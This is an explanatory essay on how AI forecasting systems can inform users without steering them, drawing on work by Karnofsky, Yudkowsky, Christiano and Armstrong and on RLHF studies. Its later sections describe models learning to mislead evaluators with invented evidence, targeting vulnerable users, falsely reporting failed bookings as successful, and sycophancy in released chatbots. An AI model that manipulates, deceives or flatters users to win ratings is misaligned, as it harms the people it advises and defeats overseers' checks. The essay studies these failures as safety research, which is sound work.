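# How an AI can report predicted outcomes without steering the user's choice

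## Asking an AI what will happen

An AI system can help a person decide by predicting what would follow from each option. Someone might ask what will happen if they sell a company, move abroad or stop taking a medicine, and then use the forecast to choose. Much of the appeal is that the person makes the decision. But if the system, or the procedure that trained it, favours answers that lead people to do a certain thing, the system makes the decision for them, and it can do so without saying anything false. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing harm, have argued since at least 2011 about how to build a system that reports what it predicts and leaves the choice to the user.

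### Actions, outcomes and probabilities

An *action* is something the user might do and asks about, and an *outcome* is what follows from it. The *predictor* is the part of the AI system that assigns probabilities to outcomes. The *report* is the message the user sees about those outcomes. The user chooses after seeing the report.

In an invented example, a patient with a serious illness can have surgery or take a drug. For surgery, the predictor gives an 80% chance that the patient will be alive in five years and a 15% chance of lasting complications. For the drug, the figures are 70% and 2%. The report is what the patient sees on the screen, which could be all four numbers, one of them, or only the sentence "surgery gives you the best chance of survival". The report can mislead the patient even if all four predictions are accurate.

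If a predictor is *calibrated*, the predicted outcome happens in about 80 of every 100 cases to which it gives an 80% chance. One patient's outcome can't prove an 80% forecast right or wrong, because the patient will be either alive or dead in five years. Each forecast also depends on an action. The 80% is the chance of survival given surgery, so it doesn't apply to a patient who takes the drug.

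To get from probabilities to a recommendation, someone has to decide how much each outcome matters. *Expected value* is the usual way to combine the two: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. Say the patient counts five years' survival as worth 100 points and lasting complications as a loss of 40. Then

- surgery: 0.80 × 100 − 0.15 × 40 = 74
- drug: 0.70 × 100 − 0.02 × 40 = 69.2

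and surgery comes out ahead. A patient who dreads complications more, and sets the loss at 90, gets 66.5 for surgery and 68.2 for the drug. The ranking flips at a loss of about 77 points. No amount of medical data will tell a predictor on which side of 77 this patient stands.

*Argmax* is an operation that searches a set of options and returns the one with the highest score. If it is run on the two treatments with the first patient's values, it returns "surgery" but not surgery's score of 74, the other treatment's 69.2, or the 40 points that went into both scores. A patient who sees only this output has to trust that it was based on their own values.

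### Why ask for forecasts and not for action

In this literature, an *agent* is an AI system that acts in the world in pursuit of a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) observes that the leading AI companies are increasingly set on building agents that can plan and act across almost every task a person can do. It argues that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals to rule out unwanted behaviour, and that a capable agent whose goal is slightly wrong may deceive people or protect itself against them. The paper proposes Scientist AI, a system trained to understand without pursuing any goal. The system builds explanations of what it has observed and assigns them probabilities. Human scientists could use it, and so could anyone who wants to check what an agent is about to do.

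*AI Safety* (2026) sketches a check of that sort. An agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and explicit criteria determine whether the patch goes ahead, waits for human approval or is blocked. If the rule is to block anything with more than, say, a 1% chance of harm, only that number affects the decision. A patient reading a forecast can also be swayed by its tone, the order of its sentences and what it leaves out, so a forecast written for a person can influence the decision in many more ways.

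### Karnofsky's tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for systems that only inform. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, published in May 2012, he explained why GiveWell did not recommend the institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI and is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He objected that the institute assumed any very capable AI would be an agent, when he thought it could just as well be a tool.

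Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors like distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. No score in the program rises when the driver follows its route, so Karnofsky argued that nothing would lead it to trick anyone.

Karnofsky described the contrast between an agent and a tool as two sets of two-step instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some parameter P, given a set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool's second step is to "summarize this calculation in a user-friendly manner", including the action, its likely intermediate outcomes and the other actions that score well. Programmers can choose the summary over the execution wherever they can separate the two steps, which Karnofsky believed they could do in most or all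 modern software. He added that neither of the tool's steps is an instruction to maximise anything in the world. In his view, it makes no sense to say that such a program wants anything, so he saw "no reason to expect its step (2) to be deceptive".

Karnofsky ruled out only trickery by the program itself. He allowed that a tool might misread a question and rank the wrong option first, and he thought a powerful one would be very dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user.

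Karnofsky also distinguished the tool from the *oracle*, an older idea. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, defines it as an AI intended only to answer questions. These definitions limit what the system can do but leave open whether it has goals. If it does, it can pursue them only through its answers, and Armstrong writes in *Oracle paper* that most oracle designs do end up with a motive to manipulate people this way. Karnofsky's tool has no goals by definition, so an AI that can only answer questions may still not be a tool.

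Karnofsky expected advanced AI to normally take the form of tools, a forecast that now looks wrong. He had lost confidence in it himself by 2016. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, might make an effective agent easier to build than an effective tool, and that modern methods made it extremely hard to see how a system reaches its conclusions. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, from 2023, quotes the essayist Gwern, who thought agents would win out over tools because they would be more intelligent and worth more money. The companies' turn to agents fits Gwern's view better than Karnofsky's. A large language model also has no separate second step for a programmer to set, since the same trained network works out the forecast and words it. People still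 ask these systems what will happen, and the commercial success of agents doesn't settle whether the answers will be free of trickery.

### The last line of the program

Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had discussed much of this a year before, in a phone call and emails that they agreed to publish. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, doubted that a machine able to predict so well could be kept harmless. On 13 May 2011, Karnofsky sketched one in two lines, the first computing a prediction from the data and a hypothetical action, and the second printing it. Five days later he sent a fuller version. The comments after the # signs are not his.

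```
utility_function = construct_utility_function(process_user_input());
    # work out what the user wants
foreach $action in $all_possible_actions {
    # take each possible action in turn
  $action_outcome = prediction_function($action,$data);
    # predict what would follow from it
  $utility = utility_function($action_outcome);
    # score that outcome by the user's wants
  if ($utility > $leading_utility) {
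    # if it beats the best score so far, remember it
    $leading_utility = $utility; $leading_action = $action; }
}
report($leading_action);
    # tell the user
```

The loop in the middle is an argmax. For the patient, it would score surgery and the drug and store "surgery" as the leading action, provided the first line had read the patient's values correctly. The patient receives nothing until `report($leading_action)` runs.

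In Karnofsky's description, working out what the user wants takes no more than a human's ability to understand what a speaker means. The prediction function turns data into predictions as people do, but on much better hardware. The data and the list of actions stay fixed. The last line, `report`, calls an interface like that of Google Maps, which breaks the action into parts and displays predictions for different times and conditions.

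He then asked which function Tallinn would worry about, and Tallinn named the prediction function. Most of the later emails discuss whether a machine with such a function would improve its own code, or whether someone would turn it into an agent by adding a simple loop around it. Tallinn does mention manipulative answers in his email of 24 June, but in a parenthesis, as an example of a side effect that the program would have to avoid.

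The last line of the pseudocode needed more attention. Google Maps can present its result easily, because a route is a line on a map and the driver can see where it goes. A full prediction for the patient would include the pain in each week after the operation, the months off work, the cost, the odds of every separate complication and much more, which is too much for anyone to read. Even the plain `print` in the two-line version would overwhelm the patient. Something has to select a few facts, order them and put them into words, and the pseudocode gives no rule for doing so.

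Armstrong argued this further in *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky. He wrote that the best plan from a very capable machine would look more like a series of commands to type or emails to send than something as legible as "cure all diseases". People could judge the plan only by the machine's own summary, so he concluded that the ability to summarise was "nearly the entirety of the problem". Eliezer Yudkowsky, who answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, also denied that the report step was trivial.

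### Informing and steering

Any useful report changes what some people do. A patient who leaned towards surgery may read about the 15% and take the drug instead, and nobody would say they had been wronged. Since informing and steering can both influence a choice, the difference between them lies in why the system sent this report and not another.

A system *informs* when it bases its report on the prediction and the user's question, and would send the same report whatever choice the user would make as a result. It *steers* when it selects a report at least partly because of the choice the report will lead the user to make. *Manipulation* is narrower, and roughly means steering that bypasses or exploits the user's judgement, though definitions differ.

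Suppose the patient might read two sentences, both true. One gives the survival figures, 80 in 100 after surgery and 70 in 100 on the drug. The other gives the complication figures, 15 in 100 after surgery and 2 in 100 on the drug. A system with the rule "give survival and complications for every treatment the patient asks about" sends both. A second system has a stock of true messages, predicts how likely the patient is to pick surgery after reading each one, and sends the message with the highest probability. It will probably send the survival figures alone. This system is also running an argmax, with messages as the options and the patient's predicted reaction as the score.

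A single report does not show which kind of system produced it, because the second system would also send all four numbers to any patient whom they would push towards surgery. To tell the two systems apart, one has to know how the system chooses what to send, or see what it sends when the predicted reaction changes. Steering need not be hostile, and steering a patient towards surgery may do them good if they really do count complications as a loss of 40. But the system has still decided for them how to trade survival against complications, and for a patient who counts complications as a loss of 90, it has decided wrongly.

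*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) makes almost the same distinction. It separates honestly predicting how agents behave and what actions lead to from making predictions in order to influence outcomes. An honest predictor in this sense can be wrong, since its data may be thin or misleading, but its answer must depend on the evidence and the model, not on any preference about what the answer will cause. It may still forecast how people will react to its answers, as one more fact about the world. The system can therefore predict the patient's probable reaction without steering, as long as that prediction plays no part in choosing what to report.

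Whether Karnofsky's program informs the user or steers them depends on how `report` works. In a comment under Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky specified a fixed algorithm for "printing" the result, with no utility function driving it, and a program built that way would inform the user. If `report` instead searches for the message with the best effect on the reader, the program contains a second argmax, and the reader is part of what it optimises. That can happen even when the intended effect is good understanding. Arbital lists as an unsolved problem how an AI could explain things to its programmers without putting them "inside an argmax" for how well it explains.

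## Choosing a report by its effect on the user

If `report` runs a search, something has to score the candidates. An obvious score is how well things turn out once the user has read the report. For every report it could send, the system predicts what the user will do, works out how good the consequences would be, and sends whichever report has the best expected result:

```
score(r)    = sum over all actions a of  P(a | r) × V(a)
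report sent = argmax over r of score(r)
```

P(a | r) is the probability that the user takes action a after reading report r. V(a) is the expected value of that action, by whatever standard the designers chose.

V(a) does not depend on the report r. Surgery is equally risky however the system describes it, leaving aside self-fulfilling forecasts. So changing the report can change the score only through P(a | r), the probability that the user chooses action a after reading r. The score is an average of the actions' values weighted by these probabilities, so it is highest when every user chooses the action with the highest value. Given enough messages to try and good predictions of how people react, the search will settle on the report that comes closest to making every user choose that action.

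### User maximization

Eliezer Yudkowsky later called this problem *user maximization*. According to Arbital's *User maximization*, anyone who tells an AI to optimise X, where X includes an interaction with the user, has told it to optimise the user. The example is an AI that chooses the policy most likely to get the user's instructions carried out. If the formula treats those instructions as a variable, the AI can raise the probability by getting the user to give it easier ones. A patient who wanted a cure might end up asking for pain relief. If the instructions are a constant, fixed before the AI produces any output, changing the patient's mind doesn't raise the probability.

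In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky makes the same point about any goal that involves dealing with users or programmers. The AI has an incentive to optimise those people too, unless its designers prevent it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) informally defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. For instance, a recommender system could have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because that can help keep them engaged.

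Arbital's *List* of alignment topics also calls user maximization *unshielded argmax*, but doesn't define the term. It most naturally means an argmax whose score depends on the user's reaction, so that the search optimises the user along with everything else. The loop in Karnofsky's pseudocode scores treatments by their predicted outcomes, using wishes the patient has already stated. It doesn't use the patient's reaction to the answer, so it isn't an unshielded argmax. A search over reports that uses P(a | r) is unshielded, because P(a | r) is the patient's reaction.

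### Five reports for one patient

Suppose a hospital's system has five messages it could send to the patient who is choosing between surgery and the drug. It has also predicted what share of such patients would choose surgery after reading each message. Call that share p. Surgery gives an 80% chance of being alive in five years and the drug 70%, so across all patients

- survival = 0.80p + 0.70(1 − p) = 0.70 + 0.10p
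- lasting complications = 0.15p + 0.02(1 − p) = 0.02 + 0.13p

With invented reactions, the five messages come out like this:

| Report | Choose surgery (p) | Alive in five years | Lasting complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table of all four figures | 50% | 75.0% | 8.5% |
| Survival figures only | 90% | 79.0% | 13.7% |
| Survival figures and a survivor's story | 97% | 79.7% | 14.6% |
| False claim that complications are rare | 99% | 79.9% | 14.9% |
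| Complication figures only | 10% | 71.0% | 3.3% |

If the hospital tells the system to maximise survival, it sends the lie. If the hospital tells it to minimise complications, it sends only the complication figures, which are true but leave out the reason anyone would have the operation. The predictor is equally accurate in both cases, so improving its medical forecasts would not help.

In this example, forbidding false statements still leaves the system with about 96% of what it could gain by steering. The system that maximises survival sends the survivor's story instead of the lie, and survival drops from 79.9% to 79.7%. Compared with the full table, the lie raises survival by 4.9 percentage points and the story by 4.7.

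The hospital could also give the system a better goal, the patient's own values. The patient who counts complications as a loss of 40 points gets 74 from surgery and 69.2 from the drug, so their expected value is 69.2 + 4.8p. This rises with p, so the search picks the lie again. For the patient who counts complications as a loss of 90, the expected value is 68.2 − 1.7p, which falls with p, so the search picks the complication figures alone. The system pushes each patient towards the treatment that suits them, but it does this by deceiving the first and withholding information from the second.

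That is the favourable case, in which the system knows what each patient cares about. Suppose instead that half the patients are of each kind and the system can't tell them apart. Suppose also that the full table leads each patient to the treatment they would prefer, which would explain why half of them choose surgery. Scored by their own preferences, the patients average (74 + 68.2) / 2 = 71.1 points. If the system sends everyone the false claim and 99% of both kinds have surgery, nearly five more patients in every hundred are alive after five years, but the average score falls to about 70.2.

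A rule that doesn't depend on p avoids all this. For example, "Give survival and complications for every treatment the patient asks about" produces the same full table whether the hospital cares most about survival or about complications, because neither goal is part of the rule. But the hospital's staff can still run the argmax by hand if they try out twenty versions of the table and keep the one that leads the most patients to choose surgery.

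### Looking for a better goal

Survival is a crude measure of an explanation, and a designer might hope that a better goal would make the search safe. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky considered why anyone would want to give the search a goal at all. If a chess computer like Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the complete explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If an AI says that a certain DNA sequence will produce a protein that cures cancer, you can't check for yourself that the protein will fold as predicted. Yudkowsky expected that after people had taken a dozen such answers on faith, someone would suggest writing into the utility function that the plan should be understandable.

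The program then scores explanations partly by their effect on the user's mind. To "explain this to the user", it would do something like model the user and the universe, predict how closely the user's beliefs will match reality, and select an explanation on that basis. Yudkowsky thought this description sounded much more dangerous than the English phrase, and he considered three things the program might try to maximise.

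One effect the AI might aim for is a good outcome for the user. It might then tell the user something false because acting on it leads to what the AI counts as good, as the survival-maximising system does when it says complications are rare. The case of the patient with the loss of 40 shows that this can happen even when the AI's idea of a good outcome is correct. When that idea is wrong, the user is even worse off, because the mistake also shapes the report they would have used to spot it.

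An AI could also choose its report by how accurate the user's resulting beliefs would be. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from Viliam Bur, a commenter in the online discussion. Someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that they won't get rid of it, that they will soon die and can't prevent it, and that the report is 99.999% reliable. It has predicted that the person will respond by ending their life at once. Their death eliminates the disease at no cost and makes the forecast true.

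Yudkowsky read this as a warning about scoring an AI on the accuracy of the predictions it explains. But the example depends on two criteria. Death is favoured because the question calls for the cheapest way out, and the accuracy criterion doesn't rule it out because announcing the death brings it about. An AI scored on accuracy alone would have no special reason to prefer a deadly answer to a harmless one that was equally sure to come true. The example therefore shows only that a demand for accuracy can't be relied on to block fatal advice when the AI is also optimising something else.

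The remaining candidate is the user's happiness. Yudkowsky objected that the procedure would exert pressure to convince the person to take drugs, and so on. A milder search would find less drastic ways to make the user happy. For example, a frightened patient probably feels better after reading that complications are rare than that 15 in 100 people have them.

Yudkowsky did not say that any one of these failures was certain, but he offered to take any proposed specification, ask for its vague parts in mathematical terms, and show a neutral judge how it would go wrong. This challenge doesn't prove that every goal must fail. But the formula at the start of this section supports him for any goal about outcomes, because the search can affect outcomes only through the user's choice. If the goal is about the user's beliefs or feelings, the search can affect the user's mind directly.

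None of the three failures applies to a report step with no goal, such as the fixed printing algorithm Karnofsky described in his comment. However, the Deep Blue example counts against this design. A fixed rule can print four numbers for a patient, but its report on a tree of billions of moves would be either unreadable or a shortened version that may leave out the point. It is more tempting to search for an explanation that works when the subject is harder to explain.

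### Explaining without optimising the listener

Arbital leaves open whether an AI could explain something well without running such a search. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modeled on the human brain, doubts it. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, from 2026, he considers an AI that provides relevant information but has no preference about what people end up wanting. He finds the idea attractive and close to how people ordinarily think about manipulation. But he thinks the most important use of advanced AI will be discovering and explaining unfamiliar truths, and he doesn't believe a brain-like AI can explain something new and unintuitive "without caring whether the person winds up understanding it".

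Byrnes wants an AI that is more like a disagreeable nerd, who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for clearer ways to correct them. He accepts that this is optimisation aimed at a person's mind. It nominally targets the person's beliefs, but beliefs and desires are entangled, so it may also change what the person wants.

His argument is strong against an AI that pays no attention to its listener, but weaker against one that optimises for something narrow. For example, a system could choose between two layouts of the full table by which one leaves more patients able to repeat all four figures, without considering which treatment they choose. Patients can pass that test and still pick either option. The system is still maximising an effect on the patient, and a search through enough layouts might find one that makes people remember the figures by frightening them. That risk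 is small with only two layouts, and persuading patients to have the operation at least doesn't improve a layout's score.

Yudkowsky described a related way to narrow the target in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016). He imagined teaching an AI what a strawberry is by having one person hold up objects in front of a webcam while a second person presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. Everything the AI has seen fits both "strawberries" and "events that make the second person press the button" as the goal. An AI that learned the second goal might study that person's psychology and find ways to get the button pressed without a strawberry. Yudkowsky called this problem "Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". One approach he suggested is to force the learned concept to be a simple, direct relation between the object and the button signal, and to forbid any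 relation that runs through the person.

The equivalent for a report would be to score how well its contents match the predictor's probabilities, and to forbid any score that depends on the reader's reaction. This would give up the feedback that Byrnes thinks an explainer needs, because a report can match the probabilities perfectly and still confuse the patient. Yudkowsky presented the strawberry problem as open, and his suggestion as a direction for research.

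### Christiano's answer: learn what people approve of

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, thought that most of these problems didn't need separate solutions. Yudkowsky's 2016 list was about building an AI that could paint all the cars on Earth pink and do nothing else, without using poisonous paint or harming people in the way. In a comment on the list, Christiano wrote that an AI could treat the instruction as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of. People would reject a plan with huge side effects, so an AI that learned to predict their judgement would learn to avoid such plans.

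The same goes for reports. Most patients would object to a system that tells them complications are rare when 15 in 100 people have them, and many would object to one that shows only half the figures. A system that had learned these objections could avoid both messages without anyone having to define lying or omission.

In comments preserved on Arbital, Christiano gave several reasons to start from learning. He argued that which of the problems are hard to learn is an empirical question, that framing a problem as a learning problem turns a vague philosophical worry into a precise technical one, and that hand-coded rules have historically not done well compared with what systems learn for themselves.

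Christiano's *Approval directed agents* sets out the procedure. For each action it could take, an AI called Arthur estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate that action if he thought about it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to actually do the rating, so Arthur can imagine him having hours for each decision, along with assistants and powerful computers. Christiano expected this to fail gracefully. If Hugh rated carelessly, Arthur would behave half-heartedly and people would soon notice, whereas an AI with slightly wrong goals would have a motive to hide the problem.

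Arthur's procedure also picks the highest-rated action, so it matters a lot whether the rating reflects Hugh's current judgement or his later one. Byrnes explains why in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, also from 2026, building on a 2018 discussion by the researcher Abram Demski. An AI that maximises the verdict a person will eventually give has reason to deceive or manipulate them into a favourable one. If the AI instead evaluates its plans by the person's current judgement, "brainwash the human" gets a low score, because the person hasn't been brainwashed yet and dislikes the idea.

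Suppose the patient rates each possible message out of 100. A patient who knows all four figures and hears about the messages in advance might give the full table 90 and the false claim 5. A patient who has read and believed the false claim feels reassured and might give it 95, while one who has read the full table might give it 70. A search for the highest-rated message would send the false claim if it used the later ratings and the full table if it used the advance ratings. With advance ratings, the patient's reaction to the message doesn't affect the score, which is an advantage of Christiano's proposal over all three of the goals that Yudkowsky considered in 2012.

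Byrnes thinks people sometimes work this way. Someone who takes pride in being honest usually won't trick a person they admire into thinking them honest, because while planning the trick they can already imagine that person's disapproval. He lists two obstacles to building an AI that works like this. No human could inspect the billions or trillions of plans involved, so the AI has to use a learned imitation of the human, which may judge plans differently from the real person. The imitation also knows only what the person knows, so it is a poor judge of plans that involve unfamiliar science. A patient's advance rating of a message about an obscure drug interaction is likewise limited by what the patient knows. Byrnes says he does not know whether either obstacle can be overcome.

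### Approval given by mistake

Christiano himself also saw that Hugh might rate an action highly because he has misunderstood it, and that an AI maximising his approval might find that action and take it. Yudkowsky pressed this objection in a long exchange with him on Arbital. He expected an approval-seeking design to find a proposal that the person would accept and that would kill them, because its search would seek out a case "where you'd approve something extreme by mistake". The AI would correctly predict the person's mistaken approval, so a more accurate model of the person would not help, and might make such cases easier to find.

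How much this matters depends on how many options the system searches. Suppose that one message in 1,000 misleads people without their noticing, and that these messages get the highest ratings of all. A system that sends the highest-rated of 10 random messages has about a 1% chance of sending a misleading one. With equally good raters, that chance rises above 99.99% if the system chooses from 10,000 messages.

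Stuart Armstrong's *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014) describes a larger-scale version of this problem. People search through descriptions of possible future worlds, inspect them, and choose the one that looks best. Armstrong argued that the winner would be a "marketing world", one optimised for passing the inspection, and that it might be terrible in every other respect. Adding a summary score and an automatic test before the human inspection doesn't solve this, because the search then finds a world that passes all three.

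Armstrong's remedy was to search fewer worlds. People could choose at random among the worlds that seem acceptable, or take the first acceptable one they come across. They could also consider only the worlds that follow from 25 yes-or-no decisions, of which there are 2^25, or about 33 million. He admitted that a thousand random worlds, though very unlikely to include a marketing world, are also unlikely to include a good one. He guessed that finding a good one might take a trillion random worlds.

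Limiting the search loses much less when a system is choosing most reports than when it is choosing future worlds. Good future worlds may be one in a trillion, but a good report on two treatments is easy to produce, and the full table is one. A system that tries three or four clear layouts loses very little by not trying a million. Subjects like the cancer protein are harder, because finding any explanation that a person can follow may take a long search.

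Christiano's defence in the exchange started from an AI that behaves safely as long as it consults a person at the important points. He then considered a copy that consults the person only occasionally, and otherwise predicts the answer and acts as if it had received it. He claimed that the copy would fail catastrophically only if it made a wrong prediction or if the original would have failed as well. He also thought that mistakes in predicting people would mostly be harmless, since an AI that slightly misjudges what someone wants is not working towards an alien goal of its own.

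On 31 December 2015, Yudkowsky accepted the claim about the copy with conditions. One was that the copy's messages to the person must not introduce any new "operator maximization", another name for user maximization. He also described how small, reasonable errors might add up. If a person would raise an important objection in about 1 round of instructions out of 100, the best guess in any single round is that they won't raise it. A copy that always makes the best guess will never predict the objection, while a real person would have about a 63% chance of raising it at least once in 100 rounds. Drawing answers at random in proportion to their probability would fix this simple version, but not the case where a person approves something by mistake.

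The two men agreed more about that case than their exchange suggests. Christiano thought a classifier, a program trained to sort examples into categories, could pick out most of the instructions that people would strongly object to. But he added that an AI should never optimise its plans to get past the classifier, because something might well go wrong. So he agreed that hard optimisation against a model of human approval is dangerous, but believed that a good design could avoid it. He proposed making the AI's internal steps approval-directed as well, so that it would never look for errors in Hugh's ratings. Rice's *Possibility of act-based agents* collects doubts about this idea. One is that nobody has spelled out what mathematics would replace the argmax, so the design may still contain one.

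None of this is experimental evidence. Christiano makes a good case that a system can learn to avoid reports that people would recognise as unacceptable if someone described them fairly, including the lie and the omission in the table. He doesn't show that the report with the highest predicted approval will be a good one. Yudkowsky gives a convincing reason why it may not be, and why better prediction wouldn't solve the problem, but he doesn't show how often this would happen in a system that compares only a few messages.

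Christiano wanted to treat the disagreement as an empirical question. Yudkowsky worried that experiments might not settle it in time, since a simple system could do well only because its test problems resembled its training problems. He was willing to see both approaches tried in parallel. Companies have since trained chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, so part of the question can now be tested.

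Learned approval is safest for the patient when it is used as a veto. A fixed rule writes the full table, and a model of what patients object to either passes it or sends it to a doctor. The model will sometimes be wrong, but the system doesn't search for its errors. It would be doing so if it kept rewriting a rejected report until the model passed one, because each further attempt makes it more likely to find a report the model wrongly passes.

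## Training on how people react

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, can lead a system to choose its reports by their effect on people, even if no programmer writes a search that does this. In RLHF, developers train a chatbot to give answers that people rate highly. People rate an answer after reading it, so the chatbot can earn a better rating by changing what they believe. Christiano's proposal could instead use ratings made in advance.

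### From ratings to a trained chatbot

Developers start with a language model that can already answer questions. As Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) set out in *RLHS*, three steps follow. First, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Next, the developers fit a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, so that its scores match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The usual formula is

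```
P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A)))
```

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time. Finally, the developers adjust the chatbot so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, minus a penalty for drifting too far from how it answered before:

```
maximise the average of  score(r) − w × log( P_new(r) / P_old(r) )
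```

P_old(r) and P_new(r) are the probabilities that the chatbot sends report r before and after the adjustment. The weight w sets how heavily the chatbot is penalized for drift.

Raters' reactions to answers affect which ones they pick, and those picks determine the scores used to train the chatbot. Suppose that patients compare the full table of survival and complications with the false claim that complications are rare, and 73% prefer the false claim because it reassures them. The reward model then scores the claim one point higher. Suppose also that before training, the chatbot sent the table 95% of the time and the claim 5% of the time. If training reaches the maximum of the formula, the claim's share rises to about 13% when w is 1, 74% when w is 0.25, and 99.9% when w is 0.1. With a small enough penalty, training gives nearly the same result as always choosing the answer that patients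 approve of most.

Liang and colleagues explain that raters make this mistake because the value of advice depends on what happens after someone acts on it, and a rater who has only read the advice has to guess. The rating therefore reflects the rater's expectations, which the advice itself has influenced. A chatbot can improve its rating by giving better advice or by making the rater more optimistic.

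Training a chatbot on ratings alone favours answers that people like. If such an answer also leads the reassured patient to pick surgery, that is a side effect. Training selects for the choice itself only if the rating depends on what the patient does.

### Wrong answers that people accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested an ordinary version of this training on real people. In one task, a language model read a long passage, picked one of two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one copy of the model on scores learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, and another on scores learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. They then gave 35 evaluators three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right. The evaluators could consult the passage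 but didn't have time to read all of it.

In the second task, a model wrote computer programs, and ten students had ten minutes to check each one. The human ratings were too few to train on, so the researchers rewarded the model when a program passed two very simple tests. Students in a pilot study had checked programs in roughly this way.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
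|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training made the models' answers hardly more correct. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, and people noticed. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. In one case it invented statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the students' own tests even when it was wrong. The students spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless.

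The models were small, and the evaluators might have caught more of the errors if they'd had more than three minutes with a long passage. But a patient reading a forecast is in much the same position as those evaluators, because the patient can't check the medical data behind it either.

### Finding the users who can be influenced

Wen and colleagues' models had no information about who would judge their answers, but a chatbot trained on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often has some. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained a chatbot using ratings from other language models that played the users.

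One of their settings is close to asking an AI what will happen. A simulated user wonders whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, and asks for advice. The user then decides, and the rest of the conversation, including the ratings, depends on how it went. The researchers made the simulated experience good for users who went ahead, which they admit is unrealistic. After training, the chatbot left out the bad consequences, although nobody had told it to encourage users, and many more of them did the harmful thing. This is steering in the full sense, because the rating depended on the user's choice and training favoured messages that led to the choice with the better rating.

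In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist about temptations such as drug use. Only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in. It learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Checking a random sample of conversations would not reliably catch this behaviour either. If a system misled 2% of a hospital's patients and the hospital inspected 50 reports at random, it would have a 36% chance of seeing no misleading ones.

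Williams and colleagues also tried using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but it backfired in a setting where the chatbot booked tickets and the booking system failed. The chatbot trained without the filter learned to say that the booking had succeeded, while the one trained with it learned to talk people out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch. Christiano had warned against optimising plans to get past a classifier, and repeated training on whatever passes a filter can have a similar effect. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests.

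All the users were simulated, so the experiments can't show how common this is among real users. They do show that a model can learn during training to identify a small group of users and treat them differently without being instructed to.

### Sycophancy in released chatbots

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a chatbot to agree with its users or flatter them too much. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release.

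The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that rewarded the model in training. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed on their own.

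OpenAI's checks before the release missed the model's sycophancy because they relied on users' approval and included no test for it. A small number of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' response. Asking users whether they are pleased will not reveal sycophancy if the training rewards a model for pleasing them. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users' ratings look good.

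*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The test questions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of these posts.

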